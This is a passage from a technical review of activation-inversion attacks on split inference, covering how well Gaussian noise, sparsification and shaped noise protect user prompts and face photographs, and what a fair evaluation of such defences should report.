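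Medical questions were slightly easier to recover. At a variance of 0.1, 96.8% of the tokens reconstructed from Qwen3 were correct, and the answers scored 2.10. The researchers attribute this to specialised terms having embeddings far from those of other words, which makes noise less likely to turn one word into another. A larger model offered no protection either. For Qwen3-30B, 96.9% of reconstructed tokens were correct on general questions at a variance of 0.1, and 8.7% at a variance of 1.

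These results are bad for Gaussian noise, but they don't rule out a useful setting. The tested variances are a factor of ten apart, and for Qwen3 the attack goes from near-complete success to near-complete failure between the two highest. A variance of 0.3 might hide much of the prompt and still give tolerable answers, or it might do neither. The variances are also hard to compare between models without knowing the size of the activations. A difference in size could explain why the attack still recovered Falcon3's prompts under noise that hid Qwen3's.

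### Which layers resist reconstruction

To explain why the attack works so well, the same researchers defined a perturbation amplification factor (PAF) for each layer, which measures how much the layer's input would have to change to account for a small change in its output. If a layer multiplies its input by 0.1, an error of 1 in the output becomes an error of 10 in the reconstructed input, so a little noise makes the reconstruction much less accurate. If the layer multiplies its input by 10, the same error shrinks to 0.1. A layer with a high PAF should therefore resist reconstruction.

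Within Falcon3-1B, the measured values ranged from 0.116 to 5.281. Non-linear activation functions had consistently low values, although many people had assumed that non-linearity makes a network harder to invert. Removing these functions is not a practical defence, because the model then repeats meaningless characters.

The paper's own check on PAF is hard to interpret. The researchers bypassed one layer at a time and repeated the attack, expecting it to succeed more often when the bypassed layer had a high PAF, which would give a positive correlation between PAF and reconstruction quality. The listed correlations are negative in all four models, between −0.59 and −0.81. Unless the table is wrong, PAF is not a reliable guide to where to cut a network.

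They also used the idea to design a defence, PriPert, which sets selected entries of the activation to zero. On Qwen3-0.6B with 70% of the entries zeroed, the answers scored 2.63 for quality, about the same as with Gaussian noise of variance 0.1. Only 18% of the reconstructed tokens were correct, compared with 94.5% under the Gaussian noise. On Falcon3-1B, the same setting lowered answer quality to 0.89.

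The server can see which entries are zero, so a determined attacker would ignore them. The paper argues that ActInv already does this because it compares activations by the angle between them. However, the angle depends on every entry of the attacker's candidate activation, so ActInv penalises a candidate for having nonzero values where the device put zeros. An attacker who compared only the entries the device kept would avoid this penalty. The same kind of change made DRAG work against DISCO, so PriPert needs to be tested against an attack modified in this way before anyone relies on it.

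### When the attacker knows the shape of the noise

A defender can also make the Gaussian noise stronger in some directions than in others. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, tested this on intermediate activations of language models. In this test, the attacker has a list of candidate prompts and tries to pick the one that produced the noisy activation.

One design put the noise in 128 directions in which prompts differ a lot but the model's predictions are not very sensitive. On Mistral-7B, an attacker who chose the candidate at the smallest ordinary distance was right only 7% of the time. With other kinds of noise that harmed the predictions equally, the attacker was right 93% to 95% of the time. The improvement disappeared when the attacker took the shape of the noise into account. That attacker ranks each candidate activation h by

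(h̃ − h)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h̃ − h)

where h̃ is the noisy activation and Σ is the covariance of the noise. The formula divides the squared difference in each direction by the noise variance there, so the noisiest directions count least. Nearly all of the noise lay in 128 directions, and the others were enough to identify the prompt. The attacker was right 100% of the time at every noise level.

This failure matters for any defence built on low-rank structure. If the defender adds noise only to the few directions that seem most revealing, an attacker who knows those directions can use the information in the others.

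Bell then tried 1,536 combinations of noise, model and layer, with 50,000 wrong candidates for the attacker to reject. A combination counted as a reasonable compromise if the model still made the same top prediction at least half the time and the best attacker found the right prompt at most half the time. None qualified, even when the first requirement was lowered from 50% to 20%.

The paper also proves a related limit. Let K be the permitted damage to the model's predictions, in nats, and let d be the number of values in the activation. For any Gaussian noise within that limit, there is some change to the activation whose squared signal-to-noise ratio is at least

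ρ²d / (2K)

where ρ sets how strongly the change may affect the predictions. With d = 768 and with ρ and K both equal to 1, this is 384, or about 26 dB, so an attacker could detect the change easily. The proof doesn't say that two real prompts ever differ in this way, and Bell acknowledges that it doesn't by itself explain the 1,536 failures.

There are two reasons not to treat the result as final. Picking a prompt from a list is easier than reconstructing it from nothing, so some settings that failed might still protect a user whose prompt the attacker could not have guessed. The tests also added noise to existing models, and training the later layers on noisy activations might have recovered some of the lost predictions.

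In a separate test without the list of candidates, Bell trained decoders to recover 32-token passages from the activations of all their tokens in GPT-2 Small, a much older and smaller model. Bell trained each decoder on the kind of noise it would face.

| Noise | Passages recovered exactly | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 99.8% |
| Equal in all directions, σ = 5 | 22.6% | 95.3% |
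| Weaker where predictions are more sensitive | 0% | 1.1% |

A decoder that saw only the last token's activation recovered 7.8% of the tokens, even without noise. Split inference sends an activation for every token, so a test that gives the attacker only one would greatly overstate the privacy of the system.

The third kind of noise in the table also withstood the attackers with candidate lists, but it did not reach the middle region either. Bell proposes redesigning the model so that its predictions depend on a narrow part of each activation, which leaves more room for noise in the rest. This reached the middle region, but the small test models became much worse at predicting text. At about 90 million parameters, their loss was 1.6 to 1.9 nats per token higher than an ordinary model's, so they gave the correct next token about a fifth or less of the probability that the ordinary model gave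 it.

### Similarity scores can miss a person's identity

Most image tests measure how closely a reconstruction matches the original, but users may care more about whether someone can recognise them. Hoefler and colleagues measured both. They sent the server the largest 5% of entries in a ResNet-18 activation, or only the positions of those entries, and trained a decoder to reconstruct photographs of faces. A face recognition program then tried to match each reconstruction to a different photograph of the same person among 211 people. Random guessing would be right 0.47% of the time.

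| What the server receives | Classifier accuracy | SSIM | Person identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full activation | 75.0% | 0.84 | 38.4% |
| Largest 5%, values and positions | 74.0% | 0.75 | 24.9% |
| Largest 5%, positions only | 63.0% | 0.75 | 24.5% |
| Positions shuffled in blocks | 50.8% | 0.50 | 1.1% |
| Random positions | 18.0% | 0.28 | 0.6% |

The positions alone identified almost as many people as the positions and values together. When none of the 211 people appeared in the decoder's training data, 20.8% of its reconstructions still had the right identity, so memorised faces do not explain the result.

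A similarity score can also exaggerate a leak. With shuffled positions, the attacker's pictures had an SSIM of 0.50, which suggests partial success, but they were generic faces that identified hardly anyone.

The choice of attack mattered just as much. Given only the positions, a pixel search with full knowledge of the weights reached an SSIM of 0.08, while the trained decoder reached 0.75. The positions form a pattern of ones and zeros, and the decoder could learn how such patterns relate to faces, but the search had no good way to measure how close its guess was.

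This study didn't add Gaussian noise, but its result strengthens the case for testing Delta's noisy one-bit residuals against a trained decoder.

### How far the attacks count against noise

These tests use weak noise with no formal guarantee, so recovering a prompt through noise of variance 0.1 does not refute differential privacy. But most of these systems could not use the noise levels that a strict privacy budget requires, because they limit accuracy too much.

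This reply works better for AsymML and Delta, which can tolerate heavy noise on the residual. An attack on the residuals from their experiments would help show whether the noise was as heavy as the stated budgets require.

Attacks are harder when the attacker does not know the device's layers. When Qiu and colleagues withheld the weights and allowed only queries, PFO's result for the early cut fell from 33.1 dB to 19.3 dB, and its SSIM from 0.95 to 0.59. However, many deployed models are public, and secrecy is a poor basis for a privacy claim because the user cannot check it.

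The strong results for faces also don't carry over fully to other pictures, because faces share a layout that a generator can learn well. On CINIC-10, a set of small photographs in the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, PFO reached only 16.8 dB and an SSIM of 0.36 from an early cut without any defence. A user sending varied photographs may therefore be safer than the face tests suggest, at least until attackers use better generators.

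The recent image attacks with the best generators have mostly targeted defences other than Gaussian noise, which is the largest gap in the evidence for images. The calculation with 512 directions suggests that these attacks would remove moderate noise well, but that is a prediction. Neither the failure of older attacks against noise nor the success of newer ones against DISCO establishes whether noise is safe.

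### What a fair test would report

A test of a noise defence has to measure privacy and accuracy on the same noisy activations. In practice, that means reporting the following.

- **The strength of the noise relative to the signal.** Researchers should measure this after training. If the defence also claims a privacy budget, readers need the clipping norm, δ and the definition of neighbouring inputs.
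- **Accuracy at that noise level.** The server's layers should train on noisy activations, and the comparison should include the same model without noise. If part of the model runs on the trusted side, its accuracy alone belongs in the table too.
- **Results from several attackers who know the defence.** At least one should train a decoder on noisy activations, and at least one should use a strong generative model. All of them should know the distribution of the noise and which entries the device has removed.
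- **Everything the operator would receive.** In training, this includes repeated activations of the same picture. *DiffusedSplitFed* (2026), a defence for medical images, trains separate decoders for protected and unprotected activations, which is good practice, but it tests only activations from the first round of training. An operator who watches many rounds could combine them.
- **What an attacker could achieve without the activation.** Bell's decoder recovered 1.1% of tokens through the strongest noise, but Bell did not test how many it would get from its knowledge of English alone, so some of that 1.1% may not be a leak at all.
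- **Absolute results, including the worst cases.** Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Schatbakhsh (2026), in *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks*, report that their defence reduces attack success by up to 35%. If the attacker had been recovering 90% of a prompt, a reduction of that size would still leave 58%, which may be enough to read it. For photographs, the results should include whether people or software can identify the subject, and how badly the most exposed users fare.

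The noise levels tested should also be close enough together to show where the attack begins to fail and where the model begins to fail. If the attack fails at a lower noise level than the model, the defence is useful against that attacker between those two levels.
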